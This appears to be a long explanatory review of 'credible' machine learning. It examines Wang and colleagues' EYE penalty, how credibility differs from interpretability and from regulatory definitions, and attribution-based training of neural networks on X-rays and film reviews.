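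The example also shows that EYE doesn't fully correct an expert's mistake. Wang and colleagues wrote that a credible model discards known features that turn out to be irrelevant. EYE shrinks the weights of known features but, like ridge regression, doesn't usually make them exactly zero. This is a small fault in practice, since a tiny weight hardly changes a prediction, but a reader would still find the feature in the model.

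### Measuring credibility

Wang and colleagues measured how closely the weights in a group matched the experts' list on simulated data, where they knew which features belonged to which group. They scaled the absolute weights to add up to 1 and compared them with a target that gives an equal share to each known feature and nothing to the others. If a group has no known features, the target gives all the weight to a single feature.

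They compared the shares p with the target shares q using the symmetric Kullback–Leibler divergence, or symmetric KL, a measure of how far apart two sets of shares are:

½ Σ (p − q) × ln(p/q)

The sum runs over the features in the group. The score is 0 when the shares are identical, and a higher score means a less credible model. The formula fails when only one of the two shares is zero, so a program has to replace zeros with small numbers. The scores depend on which numbers it uses.

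Consider a group with one unfamiliar feature and two known ones, and let the target be 2, 49 and 49 per cent instead of 0, 50 and 50. A model with shares of 20, 40 and 40 per cent scores 0.23. A model with shares of 2, 96 and 2 per cent scores 0.91, although nearly all its weight is on a known feature. The measure penalises a model heavily for leaving out one of two known features that carry much the same information. The penalty follows from the requirement of dense weights, but it's not obvious that doctors would object to a model that used one kidney test and ignored the other.

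Real data don't come with a list of groups, so Wang and colleagues used average precision instead. They ranked the features by absolute weight and calculated the fraction of known features in longer and longer lists of the top features. Average precision is usually the mean of these fractions at the positions of the known features. For example, if the only two known features rank first and fourth, the fractions are 1/1 and 2/4, and the average precision is 0.75. If they rank third and fifth, it is about 0.37.

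Average precision does not account for groups, so a model can score well on it without meeting the structure condition. Nobody has checked that condition directly on the real data.

### Simulated experts

The main simulation had about ten groups of about 20 features each. Features in the same group had a correlation of 0.95, and features in different groups were uncorrelated. Wang and colleagues marked each feature as known with a probability of one half, generated 5,000 cases and trained a logistic model with each penalty. They ran this 100 times.

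Two of the rival penalties, weighted LASSO and weighted ridge, also used the experts' list. They work like the ordinary versions but penalise unfamiliar features up to three times as heavily. Elastic net combines LASSO and ridge. OWL (ordered weighted LASSO) penalises the largest weights most.

| Penalty | Uses the experts' list | Symmetric KL, summed over groups | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| EYE | Yes | 0.442 | 0.900 |
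| Weighted LASSO | Yes | 0.929 | 0.898 |
| Weighted ridge | Yes | 1.441 | 0.899 |
| LASSO | No | 2.483 | 0.898 |
| Elastic net | No | 2.673 | 0.893 |
| OWL | Only its length | 3.125 | 0.900 |

The models predicted about equally well, but EYE was the most credible by this measure. It also did best in a simulation where the correlation within groups ranged from 0 to 0.9. LASSO became less credible as the correlation rose, since it tends to keep only one of several similar features. In another simulation, each group had ten identical features, with zero to ten of them known. EYE had the lowest divergence in groups with known features, and about the same divergence as LASSO and weighted LASSO in groups with none.

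In Wang and colleagues' main simulation, the simulated experts could be wrong about whether a group of features mattered much, but not about which of its features mattered. Wang and colleagues presented the simulation as a test of what happens when experts are wrong because they drew each group's total weight independently of the list of known features. They then divided that total equally among the group's known features and gave the others zero weight. In their example, a total of 3 and a list marking the last two of three features gives true weights of 0, 1.5 and 1.5.

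So the true weights followed the same pattern as the scoring target, which is also the pattern EYE produces when features are identical. The simulation shows that the penalty works as designed. A harder test would have put some of the true weight on unfamiliar features, as happens when experts haven't yet discovered a cause.

### Infections and deaths in hospital

The first real task was to predict which hospital patients would catch *Clostridium difficile*, a bacterium that infects the gut. Wang and colleagues used 143,602 adult stays at a large American academic hospital between 2010 and 2015. To focus on infections acquired in the hospital, they left out patients who went home or were diagnosed with the infection before their third day. About 1.09 per cent of the remaining patients became infected.

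The models made a new prediction each day from 4,739 yes-or-no features, such as drugs, procedures and locations in the hospital. Infectious disease specialists helped identify 264 of these features as known risk factors, drawing on published studies. A patient counted as high risk if the prediction ever rose above the cut-off. The researchers trained the models on the first five years and tested them on the last.

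The second task was to predict which intensive-care patients would die in hospital, based on their first two days there. The data came from the PhysioNet Challenge 2012, a public competition, and covered 4,000 patients. The researchers kept a quarter of the patients for testing. They treated 16 of the 130 features as known. These were age and 15 measurements from SAPS-I, a scoring system that doctors use to estimate the risk of death in intensive care.

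Each penalty needs a setting for its strength, and some need other settings too. For each penalty, the researchers ruled out settings whose models predicted significantly worse than that penalty's best model, then chose the sparsest model that remained.

| Model | *C. difficile*: average precision | *C. difficile*: AUC | Deaths: average precision | Deaths: AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EYE | 0.204 | 0.753 | 0.671 | 0.815 |
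| Weighted LASSO | 0.033 | 0.764 | 0.300 | 0.810 |
| LASSO | 0.032 | 0.760 | 0.131 | 0.823 |
| Weighted ridge | 0.031 | 0.768 | 0.209 | 0.810 |
| Elastic net | 0.031 | 0.754 | 0.153 | 0.818 |
| OWL | 0.028 | 0.548 | 0.108 | 0.794 |
| Known features only | 1 | 0.598 | 1 | 0.754 |
| EYE with a shuffled list | 0.031 | 0.748 | 0.589 | 0.792 |

EYE ranked known features much higher than the other penalties did. On the infection task, its average precision was about six times the next best, though Wang and colleagues describe it as an order of magnitude greater. On the other task, it was a little over twice the next best.

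EYE's AUC was 0.015 below the best on infections and 0.008 below the best on deaths. These gaps are small, but the published results include no margins of error. The last year of infection data probably included only a few hundred infected patients, so the standard error of each infection AUC would be roughly 0.01. The performance condition may well hold, but these results are not enough to confirm it.

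A model trained only on the known features has a perfect average precision because it uses no others. Its AUC for predicting infections was 0.598, not far above guesswork. Using only the features experts already accept is therefore not enough, and much of the EYE model's accuracy must have come from features outside the list. For predicting deaths, the model with only 16 known features did better, with an AUC of 0.754.

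The rivals' average precision on the infection task is strangely low, between 0.028 and 0.033. Because 264 of the 4,739 features were known risk factors, a random ranking would score about 0.056, and a model that ignored the list of known factors should score about the same. If the researchers used the standard calculation, a model that ranked all 264 below every other feature would score about 0.028, so the rivals ranked the known risk factors almost as low as possible. Many of these factors may have been too rare to gain much weight, but Wang and colleagues don't discuss this.

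EYE did better than chance, but its weights on the known features were far from dense. In its infection model, 98 per cent of the weights were near zero (less than a hundredth of the largest weight). Only about 95 features had larger weights, so at least 169 of the 264 known risk factors had almost no influence. The definition allows this if those factors weren't relevant to the outcome, but the researchers had no way to check.

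The comparison may also have disadvantaged weighted LASSO by letting it penalise unfamiliar features at most three times as heavily as known ones. Under EYE, the difference can be much larger when there are many known features. A higher limit might have improved weighted LASSO's average precision, though perhaps with some loss of accuracy.

The task of predicting deaths also raises doubt about what average precision measures. For each of 37 measurements, such as heart rate, the researchers included the highest, lowest and average value over two days. For the SAPS-I measurements, they added the most abnormal value from the first day, and they counted only this value as known. A model that relied on average heart rate therefore scored lower than one that relied on the most abnormal heart rate. A doctor would probably find both reasonable, so LASSO's low score of 0.131 doesn't mean that its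 model would have looked strange.

Because so many of these features overlap, it might seem simpler to delete the unfamiliar features that closely resemble known ones and then train an ordinary model. Wang tried this on the same data:

| Method | Average precision | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Delete unfamiliar features with a correlation above 0.4 | 0.541 | 0.760 |
| Delete those above 0.6 | 0.365 | 0.782 |
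| Delete those above 0.8 | 0.260 | 0.789 |
| EYE | 0.671 | 0.815 |

EYE did better on both measures at every cut-off. Wang attributes this to deletion ignoring the outcome. Two unfamiliar features may be equally correlated with a known feature even though only one of the two adds useful information, and a fixed cut-off keeps or deletes both. The result is good evidence for building the experts' list into training instead of using it to filter the data beforehand.

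### The shuffled lists

Wang and colleagues tested what happens if the experts are wrong by shuffling the lists, so that EYE favoured randomly chosen features. On the infection task, the AUC was 0.748, almost the same as with the real list, while average precision fell from 0.204 to 0.031. They concluded that incorrect expert knowledge does not severely bias EYE, and that a low average precision could alert people to a disagreement between experts and data.

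On the PhysioNet data, EYE with a shuffled list had an average precision of 0.589, almost twice that of any competing method, including those that used the real list. Wang and colleagues suspected that overlap between features caused this. If the features outside the real list carry much the same information as those on it, the data support either set.

The meaning of this result depends on which list the paper used for scoring, which it doesn't specify. If it compared the weights with the real list, 0.031 on the infection task makes sense, because the other penalties scored about the same. But 0.589 on deaths is hard to explain, because EYE had no information about the real list, and LASSO, which also had none, scored only 0.131.

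If they used the shuffled list, the 0.589 makes sense, because EYE favours whichever features are marked as known, and the overlap means this reduces accuracy only slightly. This reading also fits their explanation better. But the 0.031 on infections is then odd, since even a random ranking would score about 0.056 and EYE should do better than that. Neither reading explains both numbers.

If the PhysioNet result came from the shuffled list, it is awkward for the definition, because the model would have come to agree closely with a list that contained no medical knowledge while its AUC fell by only 0.023. By Wang and colleagues' measures, it would be nearly as credible as the model trained on the real list. Good agreement and accuracy would then be weak evidence that the experts were right, at least when many features carry the same information.

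### What passes as credible

The definition also ignores whether a weight is positive or negative. Suppose experts had marked asthma as known in the pneumonia study. A model in which asthma lowers the risk of death would satisfy the structure condition just as well as one in which it raises the risk. The EYE penalty, symmetric KL and average precision all depend only on the size of each weight. This definition of credibility therefore would not exclude the asthma rule, one of the best-known examples of a model contradicting medical knowledge.

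Wang and colleagues discuss earlier work on monotonicity, which means that a prediction moves in only one direction as a feature increases. They note that credible linear models satisfy this constraint. However, every linear model satisfies it, even if the direction is wrong. Wang's thesis suggests enforcing monotonicity in future work.

One fix is to ask experts for the direction of each listed factor's effect, and to require its weight to have the matching sign. This would have caught the asthma pattern. The requirement would need care, because the right sign can depend on which other features the model includes, as in Lipton's example of flu vaccination and age.

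Another limitation is that the definition treats each feature as either known or unknown, so an expert can't record that the evidence is strong for one risk factor and only suggestive for another. Wang proposes representing the experts' confidence in each feature with a number between 0 and 1. The penalty would still work with these numbers, but the definition would need a new structure condition, because it recognises only two kinds of feature.

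Unfamiliar features include plausible risk factors that nobody has studied yet, such as a new drug interaction, and features that experts are sure have nothing to do with the disease, such as a room number. Both kinds count equally against the model, because the experts can specify which features matter but not which ones shouldn't.

EYE is a general way to steer a linear model towards a chosen set of features, and nothing about the penalty is specific to medicine or credibility. Wang and colleagues point out that the set could instead contain features that doctors can act on, which might make models more actionable. Wang adds that the penalty could be adapted to favour features that are cheap to obtain. EYE produces credibility only to the extent that the chosen set represents what practitioners accept.

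Wang and colleagues acknowledged several of these limits. They covered only linear models and one form of expert knowledge, and did not claim that EYE was the best way to achieve credibility, though they said it introduced the least bias of the penalties they compared. The thesis adds that reviewing a long list of features can take experts a lot of time, and it extends the approach to neural networks.

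The researchers said less about whether their definition matches what people find credible. They argue that doctors are more likely to adopt a model whose reasons agree with established knowledge, and they conclude that EYE encourages adoption. Specialists helped draw up the list of risk factors for infection, but the researchers didn't show the finished models to doctors. They could have given some clinicians the top 20 features from the EYE model and from the LASSO model, without naming the models, and asked which list was more believable.

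## How does a credible model differ from an interpretable one?

Suppose a model predicts deaths from pneumonia using three yes-or-no features: whether a chaplain visited, whether the bed was near the nurses' station, and whether staff took blood overnight. It predicts death if at least two are yes. A nurse could learn it in a minute and predict its output for any patient, so it is interpretable by most definitions. It might be fairly accurate, since staff respond to how ill a patient looks. But it is not credible, because no doctor would accept any of the three features as a reason why people die of pneumonia.

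Wang and colleagues wrote that "interpretability does not imply credibility". For example, LASSO can keep features that are merely associated with the outcome, producing a model that is interpretable but not credible.

Uninterpretable models also rely on stand-in features. *Please Stop Explaining Black Box Models for High-Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) describes a neural network for reading X-rays that used the word "portable" in the image instead of the medical content. The word probably helped because hospitals tend to use portable machines for patients who are too ill to move. This network was neither interpretable nor credible. Its developers still found the fault, so people can discover that a model isn't credible without understanding most of how it works.

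### Does credibility require interpretability?

Wang and colleagues call interpretability "a prerequisite for credibility", but neither condition in their formal definition of credibility includes it. They argue that a credible model will be sparse because experts list few features compared with the total. This doesn't follow in general. The structure condition restricts weights only within groups of correlated features, so a linear model could give weight to 1,000 relevant, uncorrelated features and still be credible. Working through that model by hand would take hours, as it would for the intensive-care regression.

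The claim is harder to judge for a neural network. Suppose a hospital uses one to estimate risk from chest X-rays, and its saliency maps highlight the part of the lung where doctors see the infection. The doctors are pleased. But the same maps could come from any of these networks:

- one that relies on the infected area much as a radiologist would;
- one that relies on the infected area but treats a denser shadow as a sign of lower risk;
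- one that relies on something else, with maps that are simply wrong.

Rudin notes that a saliency map does not show how the network uses the part of the image the map highlights. Researchers also tend to publish maps only for images the network labelled correctly, which can create false confidence.

Another common kind of explanation is a simple model trained to imitate the opaque one. Rudin warns that the imitation can match almost every prediction while using completely different features. For example, many models use age and criminal history, but not race, to predict whether someone will be arrested again. Because both features are correlated with race in the data, an imitation that used race could be fairly accurate, and would wrongly suggest that the original model had predicted an arrest because the person was black. An imitation could also hide a feature that the original does use.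 If a developer imitated a hospital's network using only accepted risk factors, doctors would see familiar reasons even if the network was relying on the word "portable".

Pleasing explanations therefore don't make a network credible. The first of the three networks relies on what doctors accept, whether or not anyone can tell, so a model can be credible without being interpretable. But nobody can establish that a model is credible without learning something about which features it relies on.

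COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to predict reoffending, illustrates the difference between interpretability and credibility. Its owner keeps the model secret. According to Rudin, experts designed it by hand, and its documentation suggests that outsiders could interpret it if the company published it. But publishing it would not change the features it relies on. Rudin notes that these do not include the seriousness of the current crime, and that many judges may not know this.

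Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler make a claim much like Wang's in *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (2026). They call a model explainable if physicists can connect what they understand about it to existing scientific knowledge. They argue that, in general, a model must be interpretable to be explainable, because someone has to identify a part or a behaviour of the model before relating it to physics.

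Their examples suggest that checking a model's credibility can require much less understanding than simulatability does. One is a network trained to replace a slow simulation. Nobody can follow its inner workings, but physicists can vary the noise in its inputs and learn where it works and where it fails. A hospital could similarly paint over the word "portable" on some X-rays and see whether a network's predictions change. This would reveal whether the network relied on that stand-in feature, but the doctors would be no better at predicting its output for a new patient.

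The boundary is loose even in Gambhir and colleagues' own classification. They list AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, as neither interpretable nor explainable. Yet in a footnote they explain part of its design by the fact that parts of a protein that are close together have correlated histories of mutation.

### Is domain knowledge part of interpretability?

Some researchers treat agreement with domain knowledge as part of interpretability. Rudin argues that interpretability depends on the field, so no single definition can cover it. Usually, though, an interpretable model's form is restricted so that it either is useful to someone or obeys known facts about the structure of the domain, such as monotonicity, causal relationships or the laws of physics. Rudin describes a spectrum from fully transparent models to lightly constrained ones, such as models that prefer features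 experts consider important, other things being equal. EYE models fit that last description, so credibility would be a weak form of interpretability on Rudin's account.

Barbiero and colleagues go further in their position paper and do not consider a model interpretable if it lacks a structure its field requires. They conclude that an unconstrained deep network is not interpretable for medical risk scoring, however accurate it is.

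Gambhir and colleagues take the opposite view, that interpretability concerns a model's form and is independent of both data and domain knowledge. They compare it to description length, the length of the shortest full description of the model. Newton's law of gravity is equally interpretable whether the gravitational constant has its measured value or is set to 1. By the same reasoning, the pneumonia model would be equally interpretable if its weight on asthma were positive.

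Including domain knowledge has some appeal because constraints can make a model easier to follow. If you know that predicted risk never falls with age, and the model rates a 60-year-old as high risk, you can infer that it would also rate an otherwise identical 70-year-old as high risk. But a model in which risk never *rises* with age is just as easy to predict, though medically absurd. Any fixed direction helps the reader understand the model, but whether the model agrees with medicine depends on which direction is chosen.

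Doctors don't always expect monotonicity, either. Low and high potassium are both dangerous, and doctors can easily understand a risk that falls and then rises as potassium increases. Requiring the risk to only rise would make the model less medically accurate and not much easier for them to follow.

If interpretability requires agreement with domain knowledge, as it seems to for Barbiero and colleagues, the asthma rule counts against the pneumonia model's interpretability, even though the team could reject the rule only because they understood it. One of the best-known examples of people catching an error by reading a model would then involve a model that wasn't interpretable. Rudin can avoid this result, because a model that violates domain knowledge can still qualify as interpretable by being useful to someone.

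The verdict could also change even if the model and its readers' ability to follow it stayed the same. Until the 1980s, most doctors blamed stomach ulcers on acid and stress. A readable model that predicted ulcers from a bacterial infection would have conflicted with their beliefs, but it would fit what doctors believe now. The model seems to have become more credible, rather than easier to understand.

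Anyone who excludes domain knowledge from the definition of interpretability has to call the chaplain model interpretable. A rule that hospitals may use only interpretable models would then allow it, so regulators would need a separate requirement to keep it out. This seems a smaller drawback, since separate verdicts on interpretability and credibility show whether doctors rejected a model because they couldn't follow it or because they followed it and disagreed.

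Even so, understanding a model requires some domain knowledge. Gambhir and colleagues say that we can approximate how gravity behaves partly because we give the constant a meaning, "the strength of gravity", and that meaning comes from physics. A doctor likewise has to know what urea nitrogen is to understand its weight in a model. We could reasonably treat the knowledge needed to understand a model's terms as part of interpretability, and the knowledge used to judge its claims as part of credibility.

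Explainability in Gambhir's sense isn't quite the same as credibility. A doctor who knows that asthma patients often went straight to intensive care can connect the asthma weight to medical knowledge, so the weight is explainable, even though it contradicts what doctors believe about asthma itself. Conversely, astrophysicists rely on formulas for the density of dark matter halos and know how each parameter affects the result, but can't explain why the curves have the shape they do.

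### Justifiable and plausible

Researchers had separated a model's agreement with existing knowledge from its readability before 2018. In *Performance of classification models from a user perspective*, Martens, Vanthienen and colleagues (2011) proposed judging a model by its accuracy, comprehensibility and justifiability (how well it agrees with existing domain knowledge). They also proposed a way to measure justifiability and applied it to credit scoring and to predicting which customers would leave a company. Wang and colleagues cited Martens and colleagues on monotonicity but wrote that, to their knowledge, nobody had formally studied credibility.

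Tests of justifiability and credibility can find different faults. A lender might expect that a higher income never makes an applicant look less creditworthy. A model that violated this expectation would not be justifiable, but it could satisfy Wang's definition, which ignores the sign of a weight. The chaplain model might pass a justifiability test because no expert would have thought to state an expectation about chaplains, but it would fail Wang's structure condition if it ignored known features correlated with the chaplain's visits.

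*On cognitive preferences and the plausibility of rule-based models* (Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim, 2020) defines plausibility roughly as how likely a user is to accept a model as an explanation for a prediction. The paper treats plausibility as one aspect of interpretability and questions the common assumption that shorter rules are better. About 3,000 judgments by online workers showed no strong preference for shorter rules and a weak preference for longer ones in some domains.

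Plausibility in this sense depends on people's reactions, which can be mistaken. Fürnkranz and colleagues discuss biases such as the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge two things together to be more likely than one of them alone. Similarly, an extra condition can make a rule more convincing without making it more accurate. A model could therefore agree with expert knowledge but seem implausible to its users, or the reverse.

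### Credible for a stated use

Regulators and engineers often use "credibility" in a different sense. Companies submit AI results to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to show that a drug is safe, effective or well made. The FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) defines credibility as trust, based on collected evidence, in a model's performance for a particular use. The definition does not mention whether the model relies on features that experts accept.

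A company first states the question it wants to answer and exactly what the model will do. It then assesses the risk, which depends on how much the model influences the decision and how serious a wrong decision would be. Riskier uses call for stricter tests. The company plans and runs the tests, documents the results and decides whether the model is adequate.

Credibility in this sense applies to a model in a particular use, not to the model alone. The guidance gives two invented examples. Drug A can cause a life-threatening reaction, and a model alone determines which trial participants can go home after a dose instead of staying in hospital for 24 hours. The model has a lot of influence and a mistake could be serious, so the risk is high. For Drug B, a model checks images of vials to see whether they contain the right volume. A mistake could again be serious, but staff also measure a sample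 from each batch, so the model has little influence and the risk is medium.

The guidance still seems to be a draft. FDA's undated web page *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development* describes it as a draft, and the trade publication Drug Discovery News lists it as awaiting finalisation. In November 2026, the agency's main page on the subject, FDA (2026), still directed drug developers to that web page. *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* (Bilodeau, 2026) reported that the departures of the commissioner and the chief AI officer had raised doubts about how quickly the agency's AI plans would proceed. The acting commissioner said AI remained a top priority.

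In computational medicine, *Consensus statement on the credibility assessment of machine learning predictors* (Aldieri, Babarenda Gamage and colleagues, 2025) similarly defines credibility as knowing the error in a model's output for every possible input. Since this would take infinitely many experiments, researchers estimate the error from a limited number of tests.

The researchers first set the largest error that would still leave the prediction useful. Suppose a model estimates blood pressure inside the lungs, and doctors can tolerate an error of 5 units. The measurements used to test it must be accurate to within 0.5 units, and the model's error must be below 5 in every test. A single error of 6 would disqualify it, even if the average error were 1. The researchers then try to trace the errors to their sources and check whether new biases could appear in routine use.

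The statement also contains a second definition, which equates credibility with the model's lowest accuracy over all possible states of the system. The two definitions can conflict. If we know that a model is always wrong by 50 units, it is fully credible by the first definition, because we know its error perfectly, but not by the second. In practice, the limit on acceptable error resolves the conflict, because errors that large would exceed it.

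The method is also harder to apply to a risk of death, because nobody can measure a patient's true risk, only whether the patient dies or survives. Aldieri and colleagues focus on quantities that can be measured on a scale and expect other cases to raise practical but not conceptual problems.

Medical knowledge still matters under this approach because it can suggest where a tested model will fail. Aldieri and colleagues warn that a model may leave out an important quantity that hardly varied in the training data. Treatment could have been such a quantity in the pneumonia study if nearly all the asthma patients received intensive care. One of their remedies is a safety layer that blocks predictions for patients who look too different from the training patients. This might not catch the asthma problem, because an asthma patient whom the hospital is about to send home may look the same on arrival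 as those in the records who went on to intensive care.

### Being believed

In ordinary speech, a credible person is one whom others believe. *The Elements of Computer Credibility* (Fogg and Tseng, 1999) applies this idea to computers, defining credibility as believability, a quality that people perceive based mainly on how trustworthy and expert a source seems. Users make a gullibility error when they believe a computer product that isn't credible, and an incredulity error when they disbelieve one that is.

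To call either of these an error, we need a standard other than the user's belief, such as evidence of how well the model performs in its intended use. Agreement with experts is less suitable, because the experts may be wrong. A doctor who rejects an accurate model because it uses a risk factor discovered last year makes an incredulity error, even if most colleagues would also reject it.

### One model, three verdicts

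The verdict on the pneumonia project's logistic model, with its negative weight on asthma left in, differs across the three senses. It also depends on whether an insurer uses the model to predict deaths under usual care or a hospital uses it to choose which patients to send home.

Clinicians chose all 46 features for the study. If we count them all as known, the model satisfies Wang's structure condition as long as its weights are dense, and it would probably satisfy the performance condition too. Its credibility in this sense is the same for both users. If the experts had also specified the direction of each effect, the model would not be credible for either user.

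The test patients had all received usual hospital care, so the results, though old, are good evidence for the insurer but not for the hospital, which would use the model to decide whom to send home. If the model alone made that decision, its influence and the consequences of a mistake would both be high, so the use would be high-risk under the FDA's method.

Whether a doctor believes the model may depend on what the doctor has seen:

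| Sense of credibility | Predicting deaths under usual care | Choosing whom to send home |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement on features, ignoring direction | Probably credible | Probably credible |
| Evidence for the use | Fairly good | Inadequate |
| Belief of a doctor who sees only the test scores | Likely, and reasonable | Likely, but a gullibility error |
| Belief of a doctor who sees the asthma weight | Less likely, and disbelief could be an incredulity error | Less likely, and disbelief is reasonable |

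The last two rows are guesses about how doctors would react, and whether either reaction is right depends on how the model is used. The asthma weight is a good reason for a hospital to reject the model, but a poor one for an insurer.

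## Can the definition of credibility be extended to neural networks and language models?

The 2018 definition of credibility compares a linear model's weights with the experts' list. A neural network has no single weight for asthma, so researchers have to compare the list with an attribution. Agreement is then evidence about the model only if the attribution is accurate.

Training can therefore raise the agreement either by making the network rely on accepted features or by changing the attributions without changing what the network relies on. The attributions alone may not show which has happened.

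### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its prediction. An explanation can be one without the other, for example when a model learns to imitate explanations that people have written. They think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case in a court, where a judge might mistake it for the model's real reasoning about whether someone will reoffend.

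They advise researchers not to use human judgement to measure faithfulness, since people who could tell whether an explanation matched the model would not need the explanation. They also advise against using human-provided labels, because these reflect what the model *should* do. By this standard, comparing an attribution with a doctor's annotation measures plausibility.

Researchers can test faithfulness by changing the input. If an attribution is faithful, deleting the words it ranks highest should change the prediction, and keeping only those words should leave it the same. These tests are imperfect, partly because sentences with missing words are unlike the training data. Jacovi and Goldberg expect that no method will ever be strictly faithful, and want researchers to measure degrees of faithfulness.

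They also found that many tests assume that two models reason in the same way if and only if they make the same predictions. This assumption is compatible with credibility, which was meant to separate models with equal predictions and different weights, if "the same predictions" covers all possible inputs. For example, two linear models with different weights may agree on every patient in the records because two blood tests always match there. They will disagree about a patient whose tests differ, so they don't make the same predictions on all possible inputs.

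Researchers do not always distinguish faithfulness from plausibility. In the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, 56 per cent of papers claimed to evaluate faithfulness. Faruqui and Dubey (2026), in *Explanation-Aware Learning for Enhanced Interpretability in Biomedical Imaging*, trained 224 chest X-ray models and reported better "spatial faithfulness", but they meant that saliency maps agreed more closely with boxes drawn by radiologists, which is plausibility in Jacovi and Goldberg's terms.

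### Penalising the wrong pixels

An early method works on input gradients, which measure how fast the output changes as each feature changes slightly. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, asked annotators to mark the features that should *not* matter for each training case, and then trained the network to minimise

loss + λ₁ × Σ (A × gradient)² + λ₂ × Σ (weight)²

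A is 1 for a feature marked irrelevant in that case and 0 otherwise. The gradient is of the predicted log probabilities, summed over the classes. The last term is a ridge penalty.

The annotations apply to single cases because a feature may matter in one image and not in another. Ross and colleagues penalised irrelevant features instead of rewarding relevant ones because nobody knows in advance how large a relevant feature's gradient should be. Even a relevant feature can have a tiny gradient when the model is very confident.

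One test of the method used images of handwritten digits with a small grey square added in one corner. In the training images, the shade of the square indicated which digit it was. In the test images, the shade was random. An ordinary network got 99.6 per cent of the training images right but only 55 per cent of the test images, compared with 96 per cent for the same network on digits without squares. When the squares were marked as irrelevant, the penalised network matched that 96 per cent.

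The network's accuracy held up when the researchers changed the shades, which is good evidence that it had stopped relying on the squares. A map of the gradients would have been weaker evidence, because the penalty had acted directly on them.

Ross and colleagues also had a method for cases where nobody has marked anything. It trains one network, then trains another with a penalty on the features that had the largest gradients in the first, and so on. An expert can then choose among several accurate networks that rely on different features, which requires recognising good reasons but not listing them beforehand. On the digits, the second network already recovered the baseline accuracy.

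### A clean map with the same dependence

A network can have a gradient of zero for a feature that decides its prediction. Suppose an X-ray either has the word "portable" in the corner (x = 1) or doesn't (x = 0), and doctors have marked the word as irrelevant. Here are two models that use nothing else:

- Model A: score = 4x − 2
- Model B: score = 8 × max(0, x − 0.25) − 8 × max(0, x − 0.75) − 2

Model B is a small neural network with two hidden units. Its score is flat up to x = 0.25, rises until x = 0.75, and is flat after that.

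| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of disease without the word | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Probability of disease with the word | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Gradient penalty per image, before multiplying by λ₁ | 9.3 | 0 |

Both models depend entirely on the word. But x is 0 or 1 in every real image, and Model B is flat at those values, so its gradient map is blank and its penalty is zero. Painting over the word would reveal the dependence in both models, because the probability would fall from 0.88 to 0.12.

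The example shows only that such a network is possible. Training did not produce one in the digit experiment, since accuracy did not stay low when the shades were random. But researchers could not have learned this from the gradients alone.

An attribution based on deleting one word at a time can also miss rejected words that a model uses. If a model predicts "negative" whenever a review contains either of two rejected words, and a review contains both, deleting either one alone doesn't change the prediction. The attribution would therefore give both words a score of zero.

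### Matching the highlighted words

*Learning credible deep neural networks with rationale regularization* defines a credible network as one that can explain its predictions and whose explanations agree with established domain knowledge. Under this definition, credibility requires some form of interpretability. The paper's training method, CREX, uses rationales, the words an annotator highlighted to justify a label, such as "so badly put together" in a film review.

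CREX scores each word by deleting short phrases that contain it and averaging the change in the predicted probability. (For long texts, it deletes whole sentences.) Its objective has three parts besides the usual loss:

- a penalty on the absolute scores of everything outside the rationale;
- a term that favours uncertainty once the rationale has been deleted, so that the probability of the right label changes a lot and the remaining scores are even;
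- a LASSO-like penalty on all the scores in texts that have no rationale.

The objective penalises a network for staying confident after its rationale is deleted. This partly guards against clean maps that leave out words the network relies on. If the network relied on two interchangeable words outside the rationale, for example, it would still be confident without the rationale.

The researchers measured credibility with the same symmetric KL divergence as in the linear case, but compared attributions with rationales instead of weights with a list. A lower divergence means higher credibility. They trained three kinds of network on 1,500 film reviews and also tested them on 50,000 reviews from another collection.

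| Network | Divergence, ordinary → CREX | Test accuracy (%) | Accuracy on the other collection (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 2.86 → 2.24 | 93.7 → 93.8 | 74.3 → 78.4 |
| LSTM (a recurrent network) | 2.67 → 2.38 | 93.2 → 94.3 | 73.6 → 75.7 |
| Self-attention | 2.40 → 1.91 | 94.7 → 94.5 | 74.7 → 75.2 |

The divergence fell for all three, with little change in test accuracy. It's less clear how much of the drop came from the annotators. When the researchers gave the convolutional network no rationales and only penalised the size of the scores, the divergence still fell to 2.58. That drop is nearly half of the full improvement. Rationales cover a small part of each review, so any method that concentrates the scores on fewer words may bring them closer to the rationales.

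The measure also uses the kind of attribution that CREX trains on, so a low divergence partly shows that training reached its own target. The results on the other collection are more independent of that target, and they suggest that the convolutional network, at least, had learned something that carried over better to new reviews. Wrong highlights in the rationales, at a rate of 10 per cent, noticeably reduced accuracy on that collection, whereas missing highlights reduced it much less.

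### Radiologists' boxes

Faruqui and Dubey (2026) applied the same idea to medical images in *Learning from the Right Regions*, using 15,000 chest X-rays on which radiologists had drawn boxes around 14 kinds of abnormality. One X-ray can show several kinds, so the method makes a separate saliency map for each and compares it only with the boxes for that abnormality. Otherwise, a map for an enlarged heart could score well by highlighting fluid around the lungs.

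The maps come from Grad-CAM, which combines a network's internal feature maps according to how strongly each affects the output. The penalty is the share of the strongest highlighting that falls outside the boxes. The table shows the share of all highlighting that falls inside the boxes, along with F1, a score from 0 to 1 that accounts for both missed findings and false alarms.

| Network | Highlighting inside the boxes | F1 |
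|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B1 | 0.140 → 0.625 | 0.690 → 0.692 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.052 → 0.551 | 0.617 → 0.654 |
| ViT-B/32 | 0.060 → 0.403 | 0.632 → 0.618 |
| Swin-B | 0.095 → 0.570 | 0.683 → 0.699 |

The predictions hardly changed, even though the maps changed enormously. Perhaps the networks switched to evidence inside the boxes that was about as informative as what they had used before. But each cell of a Grad-CAM map represents a late stage of the network, when it may already contain information from a large part of the image. Information about the word "portable" in the corner could therefore reach a cell inside the box and be used there. The map would then look right even though the prediction still depended on the word.

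The published scores fit either account. Faruqui and Dubey acknowledge that better agreement alone does not establish causal faithfulness or clinical validity, since they used Grad-CAM for both training and evaluation. They also trained each version only once, so some of the small differences in F1 may be due to chance. Blurring the image outside the boxes, and separately inside them, would be a more direct test.

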